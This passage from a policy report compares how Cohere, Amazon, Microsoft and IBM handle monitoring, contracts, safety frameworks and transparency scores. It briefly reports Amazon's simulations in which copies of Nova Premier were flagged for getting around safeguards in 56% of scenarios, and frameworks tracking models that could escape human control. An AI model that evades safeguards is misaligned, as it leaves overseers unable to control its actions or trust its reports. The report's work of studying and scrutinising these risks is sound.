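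The change angered some customers. Chris Farris, a security researcher, argued on Securosis that it had removed much of the reason to use Bedrock, which companies had valued as a neutral intermediary between them and the model makers. InfoQ quoted a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker", and another who said their organisation couldn't legally share health data with Anthropic without a further agreement. Three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the model for an unrelated reason, a US export control order.

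The rule was milder when the model returned. In September AWS removed the wording about transferring customers' content to Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-004805* (2026), part of an automated log of contract changes. By October, AWS's *Data retention* stated that prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, were kept within AWS for up to 30 days and not shared with Anthropic.

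AWS now monitors models from the more famous developers more closely than others. For the two Fable models, it stores all traffic, and its staff may review whatever the software flags, though some large customers are exempt from storage until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, it stores only flagged traffic and reviews it automatically. Its list of models with stored traffic includes none from Amazon or Cohere. If someone misuses an Amazon or Cohere model on Bedrock and the automatic checks miss it, AWS will probably have no record to examine later.

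Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, but stored none for customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring", according to a reply on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025). Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for this option, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. Microsoft still offered it to its larger, managed customers in 2026. These customers include the organisations whose mistakes could do the most damage, though they may well be more trustworthy than average.

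How much Cohere can see of its customers' activity depends on how they reach its models. On its own API, Cohere may monitor customers' use and can demand access to the products they build, to check that they follow the rules. When customers use its models through a partner's cloud, Cohere receives almost none of their data (Cohere, 2025). Its newer partner terms still include a clause headed "No Access to Customer Data" (Cohere, 2026).

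Microsoft limits its data protection promises to systems that it or its subcontractors control. It also sells some AI services as containers, which are software packages that customers can run on their own machines. Because Microsoft doesn't control those machines, it excludes the containers from most of its data protection addendum. As a result, it is less able to see a failure and has made fewer promises that a failure could break.

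Lapses can also become more common when a developer can't see how customers use its model, because it can't fix a fault it never hears about. In 2025, for instance, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit only after newspapers had reported how the unit was using them. However, far fewer people are in a position to abuse a model on a bank's private network than a public chatbot, and the bank's staff can keep logs and investigate. The developer's lack of oversight is more worrying when the customer itself misuses the model.

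### The case for contracts

Defenders of contracts can point out that customers can enforce a contractual assurance, whereas nobody could sue over the White House or Seoul commitments. At least one developer that sells mainly to businesses has argued that public transparency doesn't suit companies like it.

The terms do give customers some power. If a customer's audit finds that Microsoft has seriously failed to comply, Microsoft must promptly fix the problem. Microsoft's data addendum also stays the same throughout a subscription, apart from terms for new features. If Cohere commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it within 15 days of a complaint, the customer can end the contract. Customers can also leave Cohere or AWS without giving a reason.

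A customer's threat to leave may worry a developer more than a threat to sue. Suppose a customer pays $200,000 a year and would otherwise stay for five more years. If it leaves, the developer loses $1 million in revenue, five times the most that a claim could normally cost under a cap of 12 months' fees. A fault that drives away dozens of customers could be a disaster for a developer with 300. The threat is weaker where switching is expensive, as for a business that has built its records and software around Microsoft's products.

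Developers also compete to reassure customers. Reuters' *Amazon looks to lure corporate customers with generative AI safety measures* reported that AWS introduced Guardrails, which lets customers filter out harmful content on Bedrock, to attract large companies worried about legal and reputational damage. Such filters can also protect the public.

The Fable episode only partly supports the case for contracts. Customers complained, and within months the rule had changed in their favour, although it isn't clear how much the complaints contributed. But the customers wanted less monitoring. Business customers are good at defending their own confidentiality, which sometimes conflicts with detecting misuse that would harm other people.

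Developers can also rewrite many of these promises. Cohere and AWS can change their agreements by posting a new version online. According to PPC Land (2026), Microsoft used to give six months' notice before letting a new AI supplier handle customers' data, but cut this to 30 days in May. A customer who objects can leave, but now has much less time to arrange it.

### Who can sue, and for how much

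A customer that suffers a large loss will probably recover only a small part of it. Suppose the insurer pays Cohere $200,000 a year and a faulty agent costs it $5 million. Under the cap, Cohere would owe at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss. It might owe nothing, because the agreement also excludes lost profits, business interruptions and losses from inaccurate information, which is one of the most common failures of language models. The cap applies even to gross negligence, as far as the law allows.

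AWS has a similar cap and also excludes lost profits, but for customers in the European Union it does not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Cohere and AWS accept unlimited liability if a model's output infringes someone's copyright, probably because customers would hesitate to buy without that protection. But Cohere accepts no liability to the customer for personal injury or death. Customers have more reason to bargain over the lawsuits they fear most than over harm to people outside the contract.

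The claimant whose records leaked is in a weaker position than the insurer. AWS states that its agreement gives no rights to third parties except in its clauses on indemnities, so she can't enforce its promises. She isn't bound by the cap either, and could try to sue the insurer or the developer for negligence. To sue the developer, she would first have to find out whose model the insurer used, and the insurer may have no duty to tell her.

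Contracts can require a business customer to pay if an outsider sues the developer and wins. AWS's customers must cover its losses from other people's claims about their use of its services, except, in the EU, to the extent that AWS's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused those losses. Cohere requires customers to cover its losses from claims over their data, or over their use of its API in combination with other companies' software. These clauses give customers a good reason to be careful, but they also weaken the developer's reason to prevent harm to outsiders, since someone else may pay for it.

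*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes a more general version of this problem. When several companies each supply part of an AI system, each can see only so far along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". In the insurer's case, the model's developer may know how it trained the model but not what the agent told the claimant, while the insurer knows what the agent said but perhaps not why. A cloud company between them may have promised not to look. Each contract can be reasonable and still leave nobody who both understands the failure and has a reason to report it.

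### What European law adds

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that plan to build on those models. The documentation must explain a model's abilities and limits well enough for these companies to meet their own legal duties. If the insurer builds its own claims agent, it is probably entitled to this documentation, but if it buys a finished agent, the seller receives the documentation.

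Developers must also keep a fuller technical file on how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. They must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers that release models under free and open-source licences are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 55, developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

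Article 53 requires developers to publish only a summary of the content they used to train the model. They don't have to publish either set of documents, and regulators must protect any confidential information they receive. A downstream provider might therefore learn of a weakness from the documentation and be unable to discuss it publicly, and a regulator could find a serious lapse and resolve it in private. The Act makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem, but the number of recorded lapses will rise only if regulators, developers or customers make more problems public.

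## Public safety commitments at Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and how far releases match them

The safety frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere contain promises about severe risks that the standard contracts leave out. The frameworks vary in how much they promise and how precisely they word it, and it is very hard to tell when a company has broken a vague promise.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the most detailed of the three. Microsoft tracks whether its models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks. It also tracks whether they could do expert-level work unsupervised, escape human control, or manipulate people on a large scale. It added the last two risks in February 2026, a year after the first version.

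Microsoft starts with general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It runs them at four points between initial training and release, and again at least every six months. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft tests it directly for dangerous abilities and rates each one low, medium, high or critical. It promises to try seriously to bring out everything the model can do in these tests, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools.

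Microsoft can release models with low or medium risk ratings. A model would rate high on CBRN weapons, for example, if it gave meaningful help to someone with a science education who wanted to make a known weapon. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium. If it can't lower the rating that far, it promises to pause both development and deployment. It also promises to publish each model's abilities, limits, evaluations and risk rating, except anything dangerous or commercially sensitive.

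Microsoft has set no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation because it is still researching how to test for these risks, so no model can currently exceed one.

The framework also covers only models that fall under frontier AI laws, and models that Microsoft has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting an OpenAI or Anthropic model for Word or Outlook probably takes far less, so most of Copilot is likely to fall outside the framework. Microsoft's general AI governance rules still apply to Copilot.

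### Amazon

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. It has one threshold for each of three risks:

- CBRN weapons: the model could guide a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one, beyond what public research or a search engine would allow
- cyberattacks: the model could help someone with roughly undergraduate knowledge to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them
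- AI research: the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon promises to test its frontier models before release and before major updates. One set of tests measures the most a model can do, and another checks whether the safeguards hold. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon won't release it until the safeguards are good enough, and senior executives must approve them.

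Amazon's thresholds govern public release, so the company could keep using a model internally even if it can't make the model safe. It does not promise to stop developing such a model. Amazon promises to publish information about the tests "in connection with" the launch of each frontier model.

### Cohere

Version 1.0 of Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* focuses on the risks that business customers face. Its main examples are discriminatory summaries of job applications, insecure code, child sexual abuse material and malware. Cohere considers the discriminatory summaries likely. It considers child sexual abuse material and malware unlikely because employers control how staff use their systems. It adds that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

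Cohere sets no thresholds for severe risks. It considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, and calls this its "bright line". Its chief scientist makes the final decision. Cohere also promises outside security testing before major releases, and says it will publish model cards and evaluation results.

Cohere's framework sets aside what the company calls potential catastrophic risks, including radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, mainly because Cohere considers the research immature. Studies of biological weapons, for example, tend to examine access to information and ignore the other steps a weapon requires, and they don't systematically compare a language model with the internet. Cohere prefers to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

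This was a reasonable complaint in early 2025, but it has since weakened. In a study of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite with nearly 800 participants, described below, the model improved people's planning of radiological attacks. The study isn't direct evidence about Cohere's models, but it shows that a developer can measure one of the risks Cohere set aside. Cohere's point about employers' controls also doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, and Cohere has released the weights of several, including Command A, for non-commercial use.

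The launch test also has problems. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of test prompts, and Cohere treats any rise below half a percentage point as insignificant. If it compares each model only with the previous one, the rate could reach almost 10% after ten releases without any of them failing the test. A model with a new dangerous ability would also pass if none of the tests covered that ability.

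### IBM

As of December 2025, IBM had not replaced its summary of existing practices with a safety framework. That month, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, not including IBM.

IBM knew what kind of models it sold when it signed the Seoul commitments, though it could argue that the commitments concern frontier models and that its Granite models are nowhere near the frontier. G42 and Naver, which don't lead the field either, published frameworks.

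### Whether they promised less than their rivals

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. All the companies in the table below promised to protect model weights, apply safeguards at release, set up some form of oversight and update their policies. They differed on the other five.

| Element | Cohere | Amazon | Microsoft | xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
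| Halt release if safeguards fall short | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt development if safeguards fall short | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bring out a model's full abilities in tests | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Say when or how often to test | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Microsoft's policy has all nine elements, like those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amazon's has eight, xAI's six and Cohere's four. The explanation that these companies promise less therefore fits Cohere and IBM quite well, but Amazon poorly and Microsoft hardly at all. Amazon and Microsoft have also repeated the core of their frameworks in reports to the OECD. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* applies the company's thresholds to its Nova models, and Microsoft's report of the same name lists the risks it tracks.

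METR recorded only whether a policy contained each element, not how demanding it was. Its comparison also predates Microsoft's 2026 revision.

### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon has published much more about its severe-risk tests than its low profile in AI would suggest. It released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, and the model has a technical report and model card. The first full account of how it performed against the severe-risk thresholds came from a team at Amazon on 7 July, 68 days after the launch. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model was safe to release.

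Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave Amazon's Nova Premier 120 biology prompts that could be requests for help with a weapon, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

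A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left this out. But the exercise was less rigorous than the framework might suggest. Amazon defines an uplift study as a controlled trial that compares people who have a model with people who don't. Nemesys's exercise had no comparison group, and the experts' prompts covered only biology, so they couldn't reveal a radiological problem.

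Amazon also ran some tests with safeguards switched on. In one hacking challenge, content filters stopped Nova Premier before it could write the final attack code. METR, which reviewed the AI research tests, noticed that filters had been active in simulated scenarios and recommended repeating some of them without safeguards. Filters can hide what a model can do, and Amazon had promised to find the limits of its models' abilities first, then test the safeguards separately.

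Amazon also had copies of Nova Premier work together or compete on research tasks in 100 simulations. Automated judges flagged worrying behaviour, such as getting around safeguards, in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed these cases and concluded that none crossed a threshold. METR checked Nova Premier's work on six tasks, found every solution either broken or clearly worse than the reference, and agreed that the model was well short of automating AI research.

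The next report was stronger. Amazon released Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, according to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), and produced a technical report and model card for the whole Nova 2 family. The severe-risk report followed on 27 January 2026, 56 days after the launch. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the much larger Nemesys study, which had nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

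Nova 2 Lite also scored 29% on a test of virology lab troubleshooting, on which expert virologists average about 22%. With step-by-step guidance, it solved 15% of 40 hacking challenges, twice Nova Premier's share.

The outside reviews covered less than the report's introduction implies. Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. The METR statement they reproduce covers only the threshold for AI research and relies mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Amazon names no outside reviewer for the cyberattack tests.

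The team also promised safety reports for later Nova models as they became generally available. Six months later Amazon began winding down most of the line, so the promise may have applied to few releases.

Ergo is too new to include in this comparison, but Amazon can't justify its release in quite the same way as Nova's. Both Nova reports list content filters and continuous monitoring among the protections that made the models safe to release. Amazon can apply these on Bedrock, but anyone who downloads Ergo can run it without them, so its safety depends much more on what the model itself can do and what it refuses to do.

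### Microsoft's MAI models and Cohere's Command models

Microsoft's promise to publish risk ratings is harder to apply to the MAI family, because many of its models may never receive one. Of the seven models Microsoft added to the family in November 2026, one is an image model, which is unlikely to fall under a frontier AI law. Another is a cybersecurity model, which relates to one of Microsoft's five tracked risks. But the laws define their scope mainly by the computing power used in training, so a small specialised model could be good at hacking and still fall outside the framework. A missing risk rating would be a breach only if the model was in scope.

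Microsoft does review such products in other ways. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The number of reviews gives some support to the lower-risk explanation, but outsiders can't tell from these totals how a particular model did.

Cohere released Command A, its main model of 2025, in March of that year and within weeks published a technical report that included safety tests. This fits its promise to publish evaluation results. Because its framework sets aside CBRN weapons and autonomy, Cohere could keep the promise without testing for either.

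The table sets out the main promises and what outsiders can establish about them.

| Company | Promise | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Publish a severe-risk framework by February 2025 | Kept | Published, then revised in 2026 |
| Amazon | The same | Kept | Published, with three thresholds |
| Cohere | The same | Partly kept | Published, but without severe-risk thresholds |
| IBM | The same | Not kept | Only a summary of existing practices as of December 2025 |
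| Amazon | Publish test information "in connection with" launch | Partly kept | Full reports came 68 and 56 days after launch |
| Amazon | Find the most a model can do | Partly kept | Some Nova Premier tests ran with filters on |
| Amazon | Complete severe-risk tests before release | Cannot be checked | Neither Nova report dates its tests |
| Amazon | Revisit the framework at least once a year | Cannot be checked | A review may leave the text unchanged |
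| Cohere | Publish evaluation results (Command A) | Kept | Technical report included safety tests |
| Cohere | Launch only without "significant regressions" | Cannot be checked | Cohere doesn't define "significant" |
| Microsoft | Test in-scope models during training | Cannot be checked | Outsiders can't observe these tests |

The clearest failure is IBM's, and it is also the easiest to see.

### Promises too vague to break

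Amazon could argue that it fully kept its promise on publication. The phrase "in connection with" sets no deadline, and the model cards may count as the promised information. If Amazon had promised full results on the day of launch, it would clearly have been 68 days late. Under the actual wording, it could dispute that even a six-month delay broke the promise.

The threshold for CBRN weapons is even harder to use against Amazon. To prove that Amazon wrongly released Nova Premier, a critic would have to show that the model could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Nobody can safely or legally run that experiment, and it's hard to imagine a test result that would prove a breach. The 44 answers that experts thought the model should have refused are worrying, but they don't prove one.

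Definitions can also shift between documents. Amazon's framework sets the cyberattack threshold at help for a "moderately skilled actor". In the Nova 2 Lite report, Krishna and colleagues at one point define it as help for a non-expert, which would let a more capable model pass, though they later return to moderately skilled attackers. Nova 2 Lite was weak enough at hacking that the difference probably didn't affect the result, but it could for a stronger model.

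Some thresholds depend on what other companies do. Amazon and Microsoft ask how much a model adds to what is already available, and Microsoft explicitly includes other developers' open-weight models in this comparison. If a rival released an open model that could help with a weapon, an equally capable Microsoft model would add less danger and might get a lower rating. There is some sense in this, since withholding the second model would achieve little, but it also means that one careless developer can loosen other companies' limits.

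In the formula for recorded lapses, a vague promise increases N, the number of promises a company could break, but its v is close to zero because nobody can demonstrate a breach. A company can therefore make many vague promises and keep a clean record.

Companies that sell mainly to consumers also make vague commitments. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is no easier to check than Amazon's "appropriate safeguards". xAI is an exception because its policy, METR notes, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can more easily see when a company misses a numerical target, and this may have contributed to xAI's poor reputation. Vague wording can help explain why the companies that sell mainly to businesses have few recorded breaches, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google seem to have more.

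### What California and the EU require

Two sets of rules now require parts of these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, applies to signatories whose models pose systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

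By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is about 6 × its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) × the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Command A, with 111 billion parameters, would reach the European threshold after about 15 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold after about 150 trillion.

Amazon and Microsoft far exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, so whether it covers them depends on how much computing power they used to train their models. Amazon is probably covered if it trained Ergo at the usual scale for frontier models. Microsoft has already rewritten its framework to match SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU Code. Cohere probably falls outside SB 53's strictest duties, but a larger Command model could bring it under the EU Code's safety chapter. IBM meets the revenue threshold, but its Granite models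 are probably too small for SB 53's strictest duties or the safety chapter to apply. All four companies signed the EU Code in 2025, but the safety chapter has little effect on a signatory until it has a model that poses systemic risk.

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report covering the model's intended uses and a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Gaps like the 56 and 68 days after the Nova launches would therefore no longer be allowed for a covered model, unless the results had already appeared elsewhere.

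The EU chapter relies more on regulators. Signatories with covered models must give the AI Office a framework and a report on each model. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Version 1.0 of Cohere's framework would not meet either standard, because it sets no thresholds for catastrophic risk. Cohere will have to set them if it trains a large enough model.

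California can penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework, but this doesn't make the framework's wording more precise, and a prosecutor would have as much trouble as a journalist in proving that a "significant regression" had occurred. The law may encourage vaguer wording, since every specific promise is now a legal risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law while the most ambitious ones had failed.

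SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not the public.

### What the companies now want from governments

Cohere and Microsoft have both taken strong public positions on regulation since September 2026. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay on Cohere's website, chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies writing them. He accuses those companies of using fear to win exemptions from competition law, and calls the result a "cartel".

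Gomez fears that a closed group of approved AI safety assessors would shut out competitors and still miss the danger. His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave three firms special status as bond raters and never published criteria for how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

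The comparison also counts against Cohere's own practice. The rating firms had a conflict of interest because the companies they rated paid them, and Cohere has a similar one because its chief scientist decides whether its models are safe enough to sell. Gomez wants rules based on scientific evidence, but a developer that doesn't test for catastrophic risks will produce little evidence about them. He also warns that AI is lowering the cost of cyberattacks faster than defences are improving, yet Cohere's framework treats malware as unlikely in business settings.

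In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argued for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants limits on AI systems that improve themselves without meaningful human oversight, and identity checks on customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. Its rivals disagree about government control. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, describes Anthropic as favouring an agency that could block releases, Google as favouring self-certification to an industry-funded body, and Meta as rejecting review before release. The paper compares the five most vocal major developers, which include Microsoft but not Cohere, Amazon or IBM.

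Microsoft has already accepted some voluntary testing under 2026 agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. But it would limit compulsory testing to the "true frontier", which might apply more to the OpenAI and Anthropic models it resells than to its own MAI models, and would probably exempt Cohere. Microsoft also distinguishes between critical incidents, which companies would have to report, and near misses, which they could share under legal protection. That protection could encourage companies to disclose more to each other and to governments without making any more information public.

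Cohere and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists them among nine company signatories, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't list Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta or xAI. Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models "within their control". That condition matters a great deal for Cohere because it can't shut down a model running on a bank's air-gapped machines.

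Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Much of the wording is noncommittal. For instance, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

The declaration is a real change for Cohere, though. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. In 2025, Cohere had set most of these risks aside as too speculative to guide its decisions. Cohere and Microsoft have now promised to help develop ways of measuring them, which is more than Google or Meta has promised under this declaration.

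## What the safety and transparency scorecards show, and whom they leave out

A scorecard is a third party's rating of several developers against one fixed list of criteria. It should depend less on fame than a list of recorded lapses does, because the raters ask the same questions about every company they include. Four scorecards rate different things:

- Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated how much 12 published safety frameworks commit companies to do. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and revised it in March 2026.
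- Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories of the White House commitments had carried them out.
- Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers out of 100 for what they disclosed about their main models and how people use them.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains grades for nine companies from a panel of seven experts.

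| Company | Safety framework | White House commitments | Transparency | Expert grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Declined | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | 39 | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Declined | Not graded |
| IBM | Not scored | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| Writer | Not scored | Did not sign | 72 | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Not scored | Did not sign | 66 | Not graded |
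| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 35 | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 31 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | 14 | F |

Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft trail OpenAI and Google in the first two columns, while IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs lead the third. None of the six has an expert grade.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, depending on how fully the framework covered it. A framework in which a company "may consider" a measure scores lower than one in which the company commits to it.

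The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Every company did badly by this standard. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from among the 12 frameworks would still reach only 51%.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
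| Google | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Microsoft and Amazon did better than Google and Meta on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, but much worse on identifying risks. Microsoft's scores are probably out of date. It added two risks to its framework in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before Anthropic revised its own framework that same month.

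The scores clearly support the explanation that few of Cohere's safety lapses become public because it has made fewer promises. For Amazon and Microsoft, the support depends on which rival they are compared with. OpenAI's framework scored nearly twice as high as theirs, but Google's and Meta's scored only two or three points higher, and differences in the raters' judgement could explain a gap that small.

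Companies with weak frameworks can have lapses too. xAI, which scored slightly lower than Amazon and Microsoft, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues mention this case to show a limit of their method, which rated what companies had written and not what they did afterwards.

### What companies published about the White House commitments

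Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Microsoft got 22 points, Amazon 20, IBM 16 and Cohere 13. OpenAI got 25, Google 23 and Meta 20, and the average was about 16.

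A company's size and resources seem to matter more here than who its customers are. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models: Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Members averaged 74%, and the ten other companies averaged 41%. Microsoft and Cohere each scored close to their group's average, at 73% and 43%.

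A company can miss a point because it broke its promise or only because it published nothing on the subject. IBM and Cohere were among 11 companies that got no points for protecting model weights. But when Wan and colleagues asked developers about such protections in 2025, IBM disclosed enough to earn the point. It seems more likely that IBM already had these protections and had never described them in public than that it introduced them in the meantime.

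Some points were also too easy to get. Companies that don't make audio or image models could automatically get all four points for the commitment on marking AI-generated content. Cohere, whose Command models generate text, appears to have gained four of its 13 points this way. Without that commitment, its score would fall to 9 out of 26, or 35%.

Recorded lapses had almost no effect on these scores. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, not press reports or leaks, and gave credit for a good step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. This is how OpenAI could come first despite having the longest list of broken promises.

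The results offer little support for the lower-risk explanation. Cohere has published much less evidence than OpenAI that it keeps its promises. But a company that keeps its promises without publishing evidence would get the same score as one that breaks them.

### Whether developers that sell to businesses are more open

Enterprise-focused developers do best on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues counted a company as enterprise-focused if it offered its main model through its own API but not through a consumer app on Google's app store. The four companies that qualified, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29.

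Cohere and Microsoft are missing from this comparison because they declined to take part. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to submit reports. The share that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. A third, which Wan and colleagues don't name, said this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Cohere fits that description best, but Microsoft, Adobe and Nvidia also declined, and all three sell to businesses.

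The two missing companies could have reversed the result if they were secretive enough. The table shows the result if both had scored 14 points, the lowest score any company received in 2025, and under other assumptions, some of them harsher.

| Comparison | Enterprise-focused average | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Companies as scored | 68 | 29 |
| Cohere and Microsoft added with 14 points each | 50 | 29 |
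| Cohere and Microsoft added with 0 points each | 45 | 29 |
| Both added with 14 points, IBM left out | 41 | 29 |
| Both added with 14 points, Anthropic counted as enterprise-focused | 49 | 26 |
| Only companies that wrote their own reports | 68 | 36 |

The enterprise-focused group stays ahead in every row, and it would lead by 16 points even if Cohere and Microsoft both scored zero. A score of 14 is probably too low for Cohere, which scored close to the average of 37 in the first edition of the index, in 2023.

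The averages are not very informative about Amazon, Cohere or Microsoft, though. Cohere and Microsoft have no score, and Amazon's score of 39 is between Google's and OpenAI's and slightly below the overall average of 41. The business-focused developers' higher average is due entirely to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Companies that expected to do well may also have been more willing to take part, so the four that did may not be typical of developers that sell to businesses.

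Effort also affected the scores. All four enterprise-focused companies wrote their own reports, which let them disclose facts they had never published. Wan and colleagues used public information to write the reports for six companies that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI. The self-written reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. Companies could then respond to their first scores, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points by doing so. The last row of the table partly adjusts for these differences by comparing the four only with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also wrote their own reports. In that comparison, the gap shrinks from 39 points to 32.

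The mix of questions also helped the enterprise-focused group. Thirty-four of the 100 points are for information about how a company built its model, such as its training data and computing power, and on these the group scored about five times as much as the rest. This information is useful to the public, but a company can reveal all of it and still say little about safety.

Seventeen of the points relate more directly to safety: five for risks, five for measures to reduce them and seven for monitoring after release. The enterprise-focused developers average 11.5 of these points and the others 4.2. The others' average is low mainly because xAI, Midjourney and Alibaba have none and Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have four or fewer. Apart from IBM, which has 16, the enterprise-focused developers are no more open about safety than OpenAI, which has 12, or Anthropic, which has 11. AI21 Labs has 11,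 Writer 10 and Amazon 9.

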